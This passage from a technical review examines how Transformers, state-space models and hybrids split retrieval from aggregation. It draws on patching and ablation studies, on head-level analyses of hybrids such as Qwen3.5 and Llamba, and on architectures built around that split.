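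- Before layer 13, the answer is still "Bob". The vector doesn't yet hold the request, and later layers collect it from the second prompt.
- At layers 15 and 16, the answer is "Paris". The vector holds the request for a city but no city yet, so the later layers find one in the second story.
- After layer 27, the answer is "Valencia", because the vector already holds the first prompt's answer.

Variengien and Winsor call the middle result *request-patching*. It shows that at the last token, the model forms its query before it fetches the content, and that the query doesn't depend on the particular story. They repeated the experiment with 18 models of 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 tasks from six domains that included question answering, translation and code. They kept only the 106 combinations of model and task in which the model was right more than 70% of the time. In 98 of these,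 the combined answer reached at least 70% of the probability the model normally gives a correct answer. The main exception was a simple induction task in large models.

The layers divide up two parts of retrieval, though, rather than separating retrieval from aggregation. All the tasks have a single answer in the text, so they can't show where a model would combine evidence from many places. The patch also affects only the last token, so the vectors for the story still come from the second prompt and include any summaries that earlier layers have written there.

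A model can also do the matching earlier if the question comes before the text. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* asked Llama-70B to find a particular kind of item in a list, such as the fruit. When the list came first, the query at the end of the prompt determined which item the model chose. When the question came first, the model marked matching items as it processed them. The researchers patched such a mark onto an item that satisfied neither of the experiment's two requests, and the model consistently chose that item when the patches were in early and middle layers. So at the last token, models commonly process the query first and the content second, but they may have done most of the selection by then.

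The clean division by layer also does not hold for individual heads. In Pythia-2.8b, Variengien and Winsor found heads that helped retrieve the city only if it had a particular name. For example, head 9 in layer 22 helped retrieve "Cusco" but contributed little for other cities. No single set of heads retrieved the answer for every input, even though retrieval happened in similar layers.

### Are heads the right unit?

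A more basic objection is that heads are the wrong units to classify, because several heads may carry out one operation together and one head may take part in several. Researchers call this *attention superposition*.

It can arise because a head's OV circuit sends the same information from a given token wherever it is sent. Suppose two heads attend to the same earlier token and add the vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$. For three different current tokens, their attention weights are (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9). The combined outputs are

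$$0.9u_1 + 0.1u_2, \qquad 0.5u_1 + 0.5u_2, \qquad 0.1u_1 + 0.9u_2$$

Later layers can treat these as three different messages, so two heads perform three operations and neither performs any of them alone. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains that models may do this when they need to extract more distinct messages from one token than they have heads.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for superposition in an 18-layer language model (*Progress on Attention*, a preliminary 2025 update from Anthropic). They trained a replacement for an attention layer, made of 100,000 features that could each move information using any mixture of the layer's heads. A second version tied each feature to one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features were harder to interpret. Another experiment suggested that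 some representations span more than one layer.

A feature that can use any mixture of heads will always fit at least as well as one that can't, so some gap was inevitable. The size of the gap and the loss of interpretability are better evidence than the existence of a gap. But the same study found that features for induction relied mainly on known induction heads, so the boundaries between heads have some meaning.

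Estimates differ widely on how common superposition is. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) found that about 25% of its learned attention units were spread over several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) split up a model's weights instead and found that the components usually spanned several heads, even for behaviour as simple as attending to the previous token. A single head can also have several functions. *Beyond Components* (2025) separated the name-mover head 9.6 in GPT-2 small into directions with different roles, including one that responds to important entities and another to the start of a sequence.

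Ablations support the case for treating individual heads as units. For example, zeroing the Aggregate Head alone lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on the dictionary task by more than 20 points. If hundreds of heads shared retrieval evenly, removing one would hardly matter. Bick and colleagues attribute retrieval to Gather and Aggregate Heads working together, not to a self-sufficient retrieval head, but each is still an identifiable head. Backup heads strengthen this argument, if anything, because they tend to make a removed head seem less important than it was.

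This reply establishes that retrieval is concentrated, but the head may also do other things. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that ablating a head with several functions disrupts all of them, so an ablation result shows that the head matters but not what it does.

The filter-head experiments get around this problem by changing heads' queries, and they show that filter heads specifically perform retrieval. The researchers took the queries of 79 filter heads in Llama-70B from a prompt with a question about fruit and put them into a prompt with a question about vehicles and a different list. The model then chose the fruit in the new list 86% of the time. The same number of function-vector heads had almost no such effect (0.2%), and concept-level induction heads had little (8%). Blocking the 79 filter heads, fewer than 2% of the total, reduced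 accuracy to 22.5% on questions the model normally answered correctly, while blocking random heads left it at 99.6%.

Patching only one of these heads was often too weak to change the answer, so the working unit here is a group of heads. The group transferred well from objects to professions but failed on rhymes, with a success rate of 4%.

No such group of heads has yet been found for aggregation. When the researchers blocked the 64 heads their method had identified for counting the fruits in a list, accuracy fell only to 89.8%. Heads identified on selection tasks also failed to transfer a request to the counting task. The intervention affected only the end of the prompt, so the model may have kept a count at earlier positions. It may also have used heads and MLP layers that the search missed. The researchers suspect that counting needs additional aggregation circuits, which they have not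 identified.

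## Do state-space and hybrid models divide the work in the same way?

The circuits described so far all come from Transformers. The general claim covers every good sequence mixer, so retrieval and aggregation should also appear in SSMs. Hybrid models offer a further test, because they contain both attention and SSM layers and training determines which layers perform each operation.

### What fits in a fixed-size state

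*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) expresses many linear-attention layers and SSMs as variants of the matrix memory described earlier, in which a head adds up key-value pairs and reads from the total with a query.

Suppose each key and each value has 64 numbers. The matrix then has 4,096 numbers, however long the text is. An attention head of the same width stores 128 numbers per token, so it reaches that total after 32 tokens and holds 12.8 million numbers after 100,000 tokens.

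The matrix can easily store an average. If every token has the same key, the matrix holds the sum of all the values, and dividing by the number of tokens gives the exact mean for a text of any length. Looking up one value is harder, because other pairs with overlapping keys interfere with the answer. For $n$ pairs with random keys and values, all of length 1, the expected squared length of this interference is $(n-1)/64$. That is 0.125 for nine pairs, 1 for 65 pairs, which is as large as the value itself, and 10 for 641 pairs.

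Newer layers use the space better. Gated DeltaNet, which several of the hybrids below use, erases some of what the matrix returns for a key before writing the new value under that key. But 64 dimensions can still hold at most 64 keys that don't interfere with one another.

Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (2026) show in *Retrievit* that the position of the query matters too. They trained models of about 150 million parameters to find a given pair of tokens, the query, in a random string and write the three tokens that followed it. On strings longer than those in training, the SSM Mamba-2 did better when the query came before the string than after it. When the query comes first, the model can discard everything that doesn't match. Larger states also helped, but even the model with the largest state did worse than a standard Transformer.

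### Gather and Aggregate Heads without attention

In Llama, one head condenses each answer option into a newline, and a later head selects among the newlines. Bick and colleagues looked for this two-step mechanism in two models that have no attention layers. Llamba-8B is a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B. Falcon-Mamba-7B uses the older Mamba-1 design and was not trained to imitate another model. SSM heads have mixing matrices, like attention heads, so the researchers could apply the same tests. They pruned each model and kept only a few heads in the last two remaining layers. The table shows MMLU accuracy, with the Llama results for comparison.

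| Heads kept in the last two layers | Llama-3.1-8B | Llamba-8B | Falcon-Mamba-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and Aggregate | 66.3% | 58.9% | 52.3% |
| Aggregate only | 24.4% | 42.2% | 35.9% |
| Gather only | 25.6% | 38.0% | 39.4% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 29.8% | 25.0% |

As in Llama, they then masked the kept heads so that each could use only the positions its role requires. They report that accuracy again stayed the same, so the proposed pattern is enough to explain what these heads contribute.

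Bick and colleagues also write that removing either kind of head reduces accuracy almost to guessing, which is true of Llama, but the two SSMs still scored between 36% and 42%. Compared with removing both kinds from Falcon-Mamba, keeping only the Aggregate Heads added 11 points, keeping only the Gather Heads added 14, and keeping both added 27. The separate gains sum to nearly the joint gain, as if the two kinds of head worked separately, whereas in Llama neither kind helped without the other. Heads in earlier layers may be doing part of both jobs, but the evidence for a two-step mechanism is clearly weaker for the SSMs than for Llama.

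Llamba fits the mechanism better, but it is poor evidence that different architectures arrive at the same solution, because it was distilled from Llama and its critical heads are in the same two layers as Llama's, 16 and 17. Falcon-Mamba is the only independent case.

The SSM heads also have smoother mixing matrices. Their Aggregate Heads put weight on the right newlines but also on neighbouring tokens, and their Gather Heads take in tokens from outside the option. An SSM has no softmax to sharpen its weights. Bick and colleagues attribute SSMs' weaker retrieval to this blurring. But when they masked out the stray weight, accuracy did not rise, which casts some doubt on their explanation. The problem may instead be how the heads divide their weight among the four newlines, which the masks didn't change.

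They also argue that SSMs need more heads for the same job. Pruned Llama needs only one Aggregate Head to keep 98% of the full model's MMLU score, while Llamba needs two to keep 95% and Falcon-Mamba needs four to keep 86%. Falcon-Mamba's count is hardly comparable with Llama's, because a "head" in Falcon-Mamba is one of 8,192 narrow channels in a layer, while Llama has 32 heads per layer.

### Taking attention out and putting it back

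Zamba2-7B is a hybrid with about six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. Bick and colleagues chose nine of its attention heads that were especially important for MMLU and set the last row of each head's attention matrix to zero, so that the final token received nothing from these heads but earlier positions were unaffected. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the score on knowledge tests stayed at about 70%. The SSM layers were intact, but without these nine heads the model selected MMLU answers only slightly better than by guessing.

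Because the researchers picked the nine heads for their effect on MMLU, some drop was certain. When they removed attention heads in order of importance on the dictionary task, they had to remove 50 to bring MMLU down to a similar level, 37.7%. The experiment is good evidence that attention does the final selection in this hybrid. It doesn't show that the SSM layers condense the options, because the nine heads could still do that at earlier positions.

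The opposite experiment started from a model with no attention. Bick and colleagues trained a Mamba-2 replacement for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B separately, then combined the replacements without joint training. The resulting model scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%. They then restored Llama's original layers one at a time. Most had little effect or lowered the MMLU score, but layer 17 raised it to 50%. Restoring only that layer's Aggregate Head, 17.24, raised it to 44%, and adding head 17.27 brought it to 50%. Two of the 1,024 heads therefore recovered half of the lost accuracy. Bick and colleagues later developed this result into a distillation method.

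They conclude that SSM layers struggle to do what an Aggregate Head does. It is safer to conclude only that a Mamba-2 layer that learns on its own imitates an Aggregate Head badly, since the ordinary Llamba-8B, which also has no attention, scores 60.7% on MMLU.

### How much does Llamba lose without its retrieval heads?

Bick and colleagues ranked Llamba-8B's heads by their importance on the dictionary task and removed the top 30. They report that the model kept over 95% of its performance on both retrieval and knowledge tasks. They attribute this to redundancy, with many weak heads sharing the work that a few strong heads do in Llama. Their results only partly support the 95% figure.

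| Test | Llamba-8B intact | 30 heads removed | Relative change | Same test in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.7% | 58.1% | −4.3% | −43.2% |
| Six knowledge tests | 69.1% | 68.2% | −1.3% | −6.0% |
| Big-Bench Hard | 11.0% | 11.4% | +3.6% | −35.7% |
| SWDE | 20.0% | 18.1% | −9.5% | −18.5% |
| LAMBADA perplexity (lower is better) | 4.09 | 7.44 | +81.9% | +115% |

The score on SWDE, which tests finding facts in web pages, falls by more than 5%. Perplexity on LAMBADA rises by 82%, so the probability of the right word falls by 45% on average (again using the geometric mean). This is close to the damage in Llama. Llamba's scores on SWDE and Big-Bench Hard were so low to begin with that neither could fall much.

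That leaves MMLU as the main evidence for redundancy, but the MMLU score may have held up because the researchers removed heads that contribute little to it. In the pruned Llamba, MMLU depended on one Gather Head and two Aggregate Heads. None of the three is among the 50 heads that the paper lists as most important for Llamba on the dictionary task, so the 30 removed heads probably didn't include them. The smaller Llamba-3B doesn't show a gradual decline either. Its MMLU score fell from 52.5% to 42.6% after the first ten removals and barely changed after that.

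### Recall through a short convolution

In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) give a different account of how SSMs retrieve. They trained small models on associative recall, where a string such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" should continue with 3. Their strings had 32 key-value pairs.

To find out where a model joins a key to its value, they replaced the relevant key in the string, which made the model's answer wrong, and then restored the original vector at a single position between the first and second layers. If restoring it at the value (the 3) corrects the answer, the first layer has attached the key to the value, as an induction circuit does. If restoring it at the final C corrects the answer, the first layer has already retrieved the 3.

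The widest Transformer gave the right answer a probability of 100%, and restoring the vector at the value recovered all of it. Mamba gave the right answer a probability of 90%. Restoring its vector at the value recovered only 5%, but restoring it at the final query recovered the full 90%, because a single Mamba layer had performed the whole task.

Besides its recurrence, that layer contains a *short convolution*, which adds to each token a weighted sum of the three tokens before it, with the same weights at every position. Without the convolution, Mamba failed to learn the task. A convolution that reached back one token gave most of the improvement. Tests inside the layer showed that the convolution usually carried the key to the position of the *next* key. In the example, the vector at F would hold information about the C before it, and the recurrence could then store and retrieve the pair.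 The convolution does the same job as a previous-token head, so Arora and colleagues count this as a form of induction too.

The mechanism also changes with the task. In a second task, related tokens could be several positions apart, as "John" and "chicken" are in "John had some chicken". Mamba learned this task even without convolutions, though less well. It then used two layers, and restoring the vector at the value recovered the correct answer, as in a Transformer.

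In reply to an earlier version of this work, which contrasted induction in Transformers with direct retrieval in SSMs, Bick and colleagues argued that models with at most three layers, trained on artificial strings, may use mechanisms that large language models don't. This warning is reasonable, since even the same small architecture switched mechanisms when the data changed in the second task. But it doesn't show that the convolution is unimportant in large models, and Bick and colleagues did not test the convolutions in Llamba or Falcon-Mamba. The two accounts are also compatible, since a convolution could join neighbouring tokens within an answer option before a Gather Head condenses the option.

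Evidence suggests that local mixing does matter in larger models. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, most of them on a trillion tokens. Some had extra short convolutions, called Canon layers, throughout the network. A version of Gated DeltaNet beat a simpler form of linear attention at every size without these layers, but the two came within 0.3 points of each other on an average of 13 benchmarks once the layers were added. Allen-Zhu suggests that the more elaborate recurrences may mainly have supplied the short-range mixing that Canon layers provide directly.

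### Which layers build the query?

One would expect the attention layers in a hybrid to retrieve and the other layers to summarise. *Who Asks, Who Answers* tested this in Qwen3.5-9B, which has 32 layers. A block of three Gated DeltaNet layers comes before each softmax-attention layer. Each prompt contained a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel, mango=wood", and the model had to give the value of one key.

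The researchers first cut the model off after each layer. Up to layer 18, its choice among the eight values was no better than guessing. When they also kept layer 19, a softmax layer, the model regained 67% of the full model's advantage over guessing. With 24 layers it regained 94%, but only 47% on knowledge tests, where its scores had risen steadily from layer to layer. This method applies the final output step to the truncated model's vectors, so it could miss an answer that an earlier layer holds in a form this step can't use. Still, the abrupt rise at a softmax layer fits the expected division of labour.

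The researchers then removed the linear-attention part of each block in turn, leaving the MLPs and all the softmax layers in place. Removing it from the first block cut accuracy from 100% to 1%. Removing it from the block just before layer 19 halved the model's preference for the right answer and cut layer 19's attention to the right dictionary entry from 0.83 to 0.06. Accuracy still stayed at 100%, evidently because later softmax layers found the answer instead.

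The first block plays a modest role in retrieval. The researchers changed a word in the dictionary, then gave the model the first block's original output for that word. In 98% of cases, the model answered as though the word had not changed. Restoring the original input embedding worked just as well, so the block mainly preserves the identity of each token. When the researchers replaced the block with a linear map that processes each token separately, retrieval accuracy stayed at 100%. Such a map moves no information between positions, so the block neither retrieves nor aggregates in this task. It does more in ordinary text, where the replacement raised perplexity from 10.6 to 44.7. Some other part of the model must join "mango" to "wood", but the experiments don't identify which part.

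The block before layer 19 determines which dictionary entry the softmax layer looks up, so the paper calls it the *Address block*. The researchers ran the model on two prompts with the same dictionary, one asking about "banana" and the other about "ginger", and copied this block's output at the last token from the first prompt into the second. The model then gave the value for "banana" in 99% of cases. Copying the output of any other block had no effect.

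Layer 19 gave the right entry the most attention on only about half of the prompts when it used a query computed without the Address block, but on every prompt when it used keys computed without the block. The block therefore shapes the query and not the dictionary's keys. In another test, the researchers copied only the block's recurrent state from the first prompt and let the model process the last token of the second prompt itself. This also redirected 99% of answers, so the fixed-size state was carrying the name of the requested key.

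The results complicate the idea that linear layers only summarise, because here a linear layer supplies the query that an attention layer needs to retrieve the right item. A small state is enough for the Address block's task, since the name of the requested key occurs only a few tokens before the end of the prompt and the block has to carry just this one word forward. Content gatherers in GPT-2 medium similarly collect a few words from the question to form a query. We can call this step a small summary of the question, but it is also part of retrieval.

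Other models work similarly, including the Granite 4.0 hybrids, which use Mamba-2. The researchers replaced both Address blocks in Granite4.0-7B with the one from Qwen3.5-9B, using fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors. Accuracy was 94%, compared with 0% without any Address block and 18% when they switched off the recurrent part of the inserted block. Transplanting from Granite into Qwen worked poorly, with 46% accuracy compared with 35% without any Address block.

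The Address blocks are less essential in some of the larger Qwen3.5 models. The table gives averages over three ways of wording the prompt.

| Model | Accuracy without Address blocks | Answers redirected by copying their output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 6% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 41% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34% | 75% |

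In the two largest models, several Address blocks guide different softmax layers, so the researchers had to copy all their outputs together. Qwen3.5-27B's output follows its Address blocks almost every time, yet its accuracy stays perfect when they are ablated, so ablation alone would have suggested that they have no effect. Other layers must carry a weaker copy of the request, which takes effect only when the main signal is missing.

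### When recall and general prediction come apart

If exact recall needs attention and most other prediction doesn't, removing attention layers should damage recall much more than general performance. To measure this, Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained 72 models with six kinds of linear layer, two sizes (340 million and 1.3 billion parameters) and different proportions of full attention. The table shows averages across the six kinds of linear layer.

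| Linear layers per full-attention layer | General language tests | Recall tests |
|---|---|---|
| No full attention | 0.472 | 0.256 |
| 24 | 0.476 | 0.338 |
| 12 | 0.478 | 0.340 |
| 6 | 0.480 | 0.390 |
| 3 | 0.479 | 0.397 |

General performance hardly changes, but recall rises by more than half. The recall tests come from RULER, a set of artificial long-context tasks on which the Transformer baseline scored 0.423.

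RULER also includes aggregation tasks, in which a model must report the most common words in a long text. Scores on these tasks showed no clear relation to the amount of full attention, as we would expect if linear layers can keep such counts themselves. But all the scores were low. The Transformer scored 0.284, and the best hybrid of each of four kinds scored between 0.063 and 0.412. The lack of a pattern may be partly because models couldn't do the task.

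The recall averages exclude two of the six kinds of linear layer because hybrids that used them had almost no recall at any ratio. One of these was RetNet, whose state fades at a fixed rate whatever the text contains. If the attention layers handled retrieval alone, these hybrids should have had good recall too. Their failure fits the finding that attention depends on linear layers for its query, although Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

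Allen-Zhu found the same separation in larger models without any full attention. With Canon layers, even simple linear attention beat Transformers on the benchmark average at every size up to 8 billion parameters. But when Allen-Zhu hid a few short statements about birth years among 500 unrelated tokens and asked for one of the years, every linear model did worse than the Transformers of its size. At two of the three sizes, the linear models had trained on texts three or four times as long as the Transformers' texts, which should have helped them.

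*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compares how well Olmo 3, a Transformer, and Olmo Hybrid predict individual tokens. Both models have about 7 billion parameters, and their training was closely matched. The hybrid was better on most kinds of token. Its advantage averaged 0.038 nats on content words such as nouns and verbs, and 0.024 nats on function words such as "the" and "of". The advantage almost disappeared on long phrases that had already occurred in the text. Repetition is only a rough sign of copying, but the result suggests that recurrent layers add little to what a Transformer can already do on these tokens.

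In a comparison of three models with a billion parameters each, a purely recurrent model and a Transformer had roughly the same overall loss by the later stages of training because two differences cancelled out. The recurrent model was 0.10 to 0.20 nats worse on tokens that completed a repeated five-token phrase, which means it assigned the right token a probability 10% to 18% lower. It was better than the Transformer on content words that did not complete a repeated phrase.

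Some tests fit this division less neatly. Li and Merrill also gave the two Olmo models artificial texts that linked two people to different attributes, inserted up to 1,024 tokens of filler, and asked which person had a particular attribute. The hybrid did better even though this looks like a dictionary lookup, and the Transformer fell below chance at some distances. When the task was to close a bracket opened earlier, the Transformer did better at every distance. Li and Merrill attribute the hybrid's advantage to its ability to track changing states, but better queries could also contribute when the question is worded differently from the original statement.

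In *Retrievit*, too, Pantazopoulos and colleagues found that hybrids sometimes beat Transformers at exact recall. The hybrids needed fewer examples than Transformers, and about a tenth as many as pure SSMs, to learn to copy the tokens after a given pair. After training on strings of up to 100 tokens, they remained nearly perfect on longer strings until around 1,000 tokens. So the SSM layers contributed to retrieval, perhaps by supplying information about the order of nearby tokens, since Transformers without position information learned as slowly as SSMs. Transformers did best on a second task, in which the models had to give the position of a token instead of copying what followed it. Models with SSM layers learned positions gradually, starting from the two ends of the string.

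### Do the recurrent layers remember the distant past?

A hybrid's recurrent layers can in principle carry a summary of the whole text. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, tested whether they do. They trained six small hybrids on texts of up to 16,000 tokens. Three alternated full attention with recurrent layers, and the other three alternated it with attention limited to a window of the latest 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens.

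Researchers took trained hybrid models, restricted one kind of layer at a time to roughly the last 2,048 tokens, and measured the error on a test of long-context prediction. Restricting full attention raised the error sharply in every hybrid, while restricting the recurrent layers made almost no difference. In a separate test, they hid a sentence in a long text and trained a classifier to identify it from the vector at the final token. The classifier's accuracy rose almost only at full-attention layers.

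The recurrent layers did not retrieve from far away, and they don't seem to have kept much of a summary of distant text either. This is evidence against both halves of the simple picture, in which recurrent layers keep the gist of a long text while attention retrieves details. The models had only about 100 million parameters, and a test designed around long-context ability may miss a slow influence on tone or topic. But the result agrees with other evidence about these layers. Short convolutions join neighbouring tokens, and the Address block carries a word forward from a few tokens back. These hybrids may divide the work between nearby and distant text more than between summaries and details.

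The choice of the other layer still affected how soon the hybrids learned to retrieve. Long-context error differed a good deal between designs with little training, but the differences nearly disappeared with more. Ordinary prediction loss was almost the same across designs throughout. Too little training may therefore explain part of RetNet's failure. One of the hybrids that caught up used Lightning Attention, which updates its state in the same way as RetNet, but it had far more full attention and up to 1,000 training tokens per parameter, compared with about 77 for the larger RetNet hybrids.

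The hybrid with the 2,048-token window learned most slowly, even though its local layers could attend to the most text. Retrieval heads formed later in its full-attention layers than in those of hybrids with smaller windows. Qiao and colleagues call this "large-window laziness" and suggest that a wide window already covers most of what the model needs to predict the next token, so the model gains little from learning to look further back with full attention.

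## Do models designed around the split work?

If retrieval and aggregation can be separated, a model that uses attention only for retrieval should keep most of a Transformer's ability. Some designers have tested this by replacing most of the attention heads in a trained Transformer. Others have built new models in which one component searches the text and another processes the results.

### Keeping ten attention heads

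Bick and colleagues converted two small Transformers, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, into hybrids using a method they call retrieval-aware distillation. They ranked the attention heads by how far zeroing each one lowered accuracy on the dictionary task. They kept the most important heads, with their original weights, and replaced each of the others with a Mamba-2 head. They then trained the hybrid on 12 billion tokens, first to reproduce the outputs of the Transformer's blocks and then its predictions.

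The table shows the Llama hybrid's accuracy in per cent. The original model has 512 heads.

| Attention heads kept | LAMBADA | MMLU | GSM8K | SWDE | Dictionary task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.7 | 39.2 | 25.1 | 27.7 | 13.2 |
| 5 | 53.6 | 40.3 | 30.0 | 66.0 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 54.2 | 42.1 | 34.4 | 71.1 | 99.0 |
| 20 | 55.0 | 43.0 | 34.0 | 72.5 | 99.3 |
| 512, with the same distillation | 56.0 | 45.0 | 35.8 | 75.3 | 99.4 |
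| 512, original model | 60.1 | 46.0 | 33.1 | 78.6 | 99.3 |

With ten attention heads, 2% of the total, the hybrid's average on these five tests was 95% of the original's, compared with 49% for a hybrid without attention. For Qwen, the figure rose from 52% to 96%. On six tests of knowledge and common sense, both hybrids' averages were at least 99% of the originals' even without attention heads. These results are close to what the split predicts.

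The 95% is somewhat inflated because the average includes the task that Bick and colleagues used to choose the heads. Without that task, the Llama figure rises from 66% to 93%. The gains also vary by task. Ten heads recovered most of the loss on SWDE, but only half of the difference on MMLU between the hybrid without attention and the distilled model with all 512 heads. The hybrid beat the original on GSM8K, but so did the distilled model with all its heads, probably because half of the training text was mathematical.

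Next, Bick and colleagues kept 20 attention heads and shrank the SSM heads' state dimension from 64 to 8. The average retrieval score fell from 95.8% to 90.0% of the original model's, while the average knowledge score did not fall. At a state dimension of 4, the retrieval average was 81%, compared with 49% for a model with a state dimension of 64 and no attention. They conclude that pure SSMs need large states mostly to make up for missing retrieval.

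They calculate that their hybrid needs 11.0 MB of memory for a text of 4,096 tokens, compared with 35.8 MB for a hybrid that keeps attention in a quarter of its layers and 134.2 MB for Llama. However, the 11.0 MB figure is for ten attention heads with a state dimension of 8, while the accuracy tests of the small state used 20 heads. By the same formula, 20 heads would need about 21.5 MB, so the tested model saves less memory than the 11.0 MB figure implies.

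The separation isn't complete either. Bick and colleagues zeroed each head in the finished hybrid individually. Accuracy on the dictionary task fell below 70% for 11 of the 20 attention heads, but also for 5 of the 492 SSM heads. Zeroing one of those SSM heads lowered accuracy to 1.6%, about as low as zeroing the most important attention heads did. That SSM head may help to build the query, as the Address block does in Qwen3.5, but the researchers did not test this.

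### Does it matter which heads stay?

Bick and colleagues did not report a hybrid with ten heads chosen at random, so any ten heads might be enough. They did compare their chosen heads with hybrids that kept whole layers of attention, and found that the choice of layers mattered. With four such layers, the retrieval average ranged from 89% to 98% of the original model's, depending on which layers were kept.

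*HydraHead* includes that kind of control. It keeps a quarter of the heads in Qwen3-1.7B as full attention and replaces the rest with Gated DeltaNet. The researchers rank the heads by activation patching and use path patching to find the earlier heads that feed into the important ones. The table compares five ways of choosing the same number of heads.

| Heads kept as attention | One needle, 16,000–32,000 tokens | One needle, 64,000–256,000 tokens | Harder reasoning tests |
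|---|---|---|---|
| Same positions in every layer | 85.6% | 62.6% | 28.7% |
| Random within each layer | 87.1% | 65.3% | 27.9% |
| Random across the model | 59.4% | 33.0% | 26.2% |
| Highest-ranked in each layer | 91.1% | 65.2% | 31.9% |
| Highest-ranked across the model | 98.7% | 81.7% | 31.7% |

The choice of heads clearly matters when their number is held constant. But the ranking came from shorter versions of the same needle tasks, so it may not work as well for other kinds of retrieval. How the heads are spread across layers matters too, since heads chosen at random within each layer did much better than heads chosen at random from the whole model.

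A few critical heads also don't seem to be enough. By the researchers' threshold, only 29 heads were critical for long-context retrieval. When they cut the share of attention heads from a quarter to an eighth, about 56 heads, the score at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens fell from 98.7% to 81.4%. Keeping the same number of heads but at least one in every layer raised that score to 88.7%, and the score on the longer texts from 58.1% to 81.0%. These changes should have mattered less if retrieval depended only on the critical heads. However, the ranking also considered general ability, so the smaller set may have left out some of the 29.

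*Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) proposes RTPurbo, which lets 15% of the heads attend to the whole text and limits the others to the first four tokens and the latest 8,192. It uses no SSM heads. To choose the 15%, Zhou, Li and colleagues put the same passage at both ends of a long document and measured how much attention each head sent from the second copy to the first. During generation, these retrieval heads use vectors of 16 numbers to estimate which tokens are relevant, then attend only to the tokens expected to receive 90% of the attention in total.

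After about 600 steps of training on the sparse version, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters averaged 90.0% on RULER at 32,000 tokens, compared with 89.7% for full attention. At 64,000 tokens it averaged 85.5%, compared with 86.2%. RazorAttention, an earlier method that involves no training, scored 88.7% and 85.1% with the same share of retrieval heads. The RazorAttention result is better evidence about ordinary Transformers than results from distillation, because no training could have moved retrieval into the chosen heads. A comparison with a random 15% of heads would strengthen this evidence.

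However, the retrieval heads do more than pick out single items. On a needle question, two tokens received 97% of a retrieval head's attention. At the word "Galápagos" in a long passage, it took about 8,000 tokens to account for 90% of the attention. When Zhou and colleagues fixed the number of tokens at 4,096, the RULER average at 64,000 tokens fell to 70.5%. Accuracy on finding the most frequent words, an aggregation task, fell from 81.4% to 62.0%. The heads with access to the whole text therefore also seem to do some of the long-range aggregation. RTPurbo separates distant text from nearby text more than it separates retrieval from aggregation.

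### Selecting text before processing it

Avey, which Hammoud and Acharya (2025), in *Don't Pay Attention*, introduced, has neither attention nor a recurrent state. It cuts the text into pieces of 64 tokens. A component called the ranker then compares the current piece $S_c$ with each earlier piece $S_p$:

$$\text{score}(S_c, S_p) = \sum_{i \in S_c} \max_{j \in S_p} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

For each token in the current piece, the formula finds the most similar token in the earlier piece and then adds up those similarities. The ranker selects the seven earlier pieces with the highest scores and scales each by its score relative to the highest. A stack of layers called the neural processor combines these seven pieces with the current one, so it never handles more than 512 tokens at once.

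Hammoud and Acharya trained Avey and three competing models on 100 billion tokens each. The table gives each model's average accuracy on seven short tests of reasoning and common sense.

| Approximate size | Avey | Transformer | Mamba | RWKV-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 42.3% | 41.7% | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| 500 million | 46.8% | 46.7% | 48.2% | 48.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 51.5% | 52.5% | 52.7% | 53.2% |

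Avey did slightly better than the Transformer at the two smaller sizes but came last at the largest. On a needle test with 64,000 tokens, the 500-million-parameter Avey scored 97.8%, while Mamba scored 0% and RWKV-7, a linear-attention model, scored 0.8%. The Transformer, trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, failed on longer ones. This comparison mainly tests unfamiliar lengths, because Avey's processor receives at most 512 tokens however long the text is, whereas the other models processed texts up to 32 times as long as any in their training. A Transformer trained on long texts would make a fairer comparison.

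Avey doesn't strictly separate selecting tokens from combining them, because the processor also selects when it weights tokens by their similarity to one another. The ranker runs once, before the first layer, so it can't use one result to search for another. It also has to keep the earlier text, so Avey's memory still grows. *Avey-B* (Acharya and Hammoud, 2026) later adapted the design to read text in both directions, and the adapted model outperformed four Transformer encoders at classifying tokens and searching documents.

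### Finishing long-range retrieval halfway through the model

The Global State Model, which Zheng, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *GSM*, describe, puts all its long-range retrieval in the first half of its layers, the encoder. At three points, the encoder attends to selected earlier positions and adds the result to a running total $r_t$. The second and third queries include what the encoder has already retrieved, so one search can guide the next. The encoder then adds the total to its own final vector $e_t$:

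$$z_t = e_t + r_t$$

The model turns each $z_t$ into one key-value entry. The second half of the layers, the decoder, can attend only to the latest entries (640 in the largest model). Distant information reaches the decoder only if the encoder has put it into one of those entries.

Zheng and colleagues compared GSM with models of the same size based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an efficient design whose decoder still searches the text. On ten short tests, GSM averaged 53.3% against 53.5% at 1.5 billion parameters, 55.9% against 55.6% at 8 billion, and 58.5% against 58.1% at 30 billion. The two larger models use only 1.5 and 3 billion parameters for each token, respectively. With texts of 256,000 tokens, the largest GSM processed the prompt 3.4 times as fast as the DeepSeek-based model and used 40% less cache, but generated new tokens only about 1.2 times as fast.

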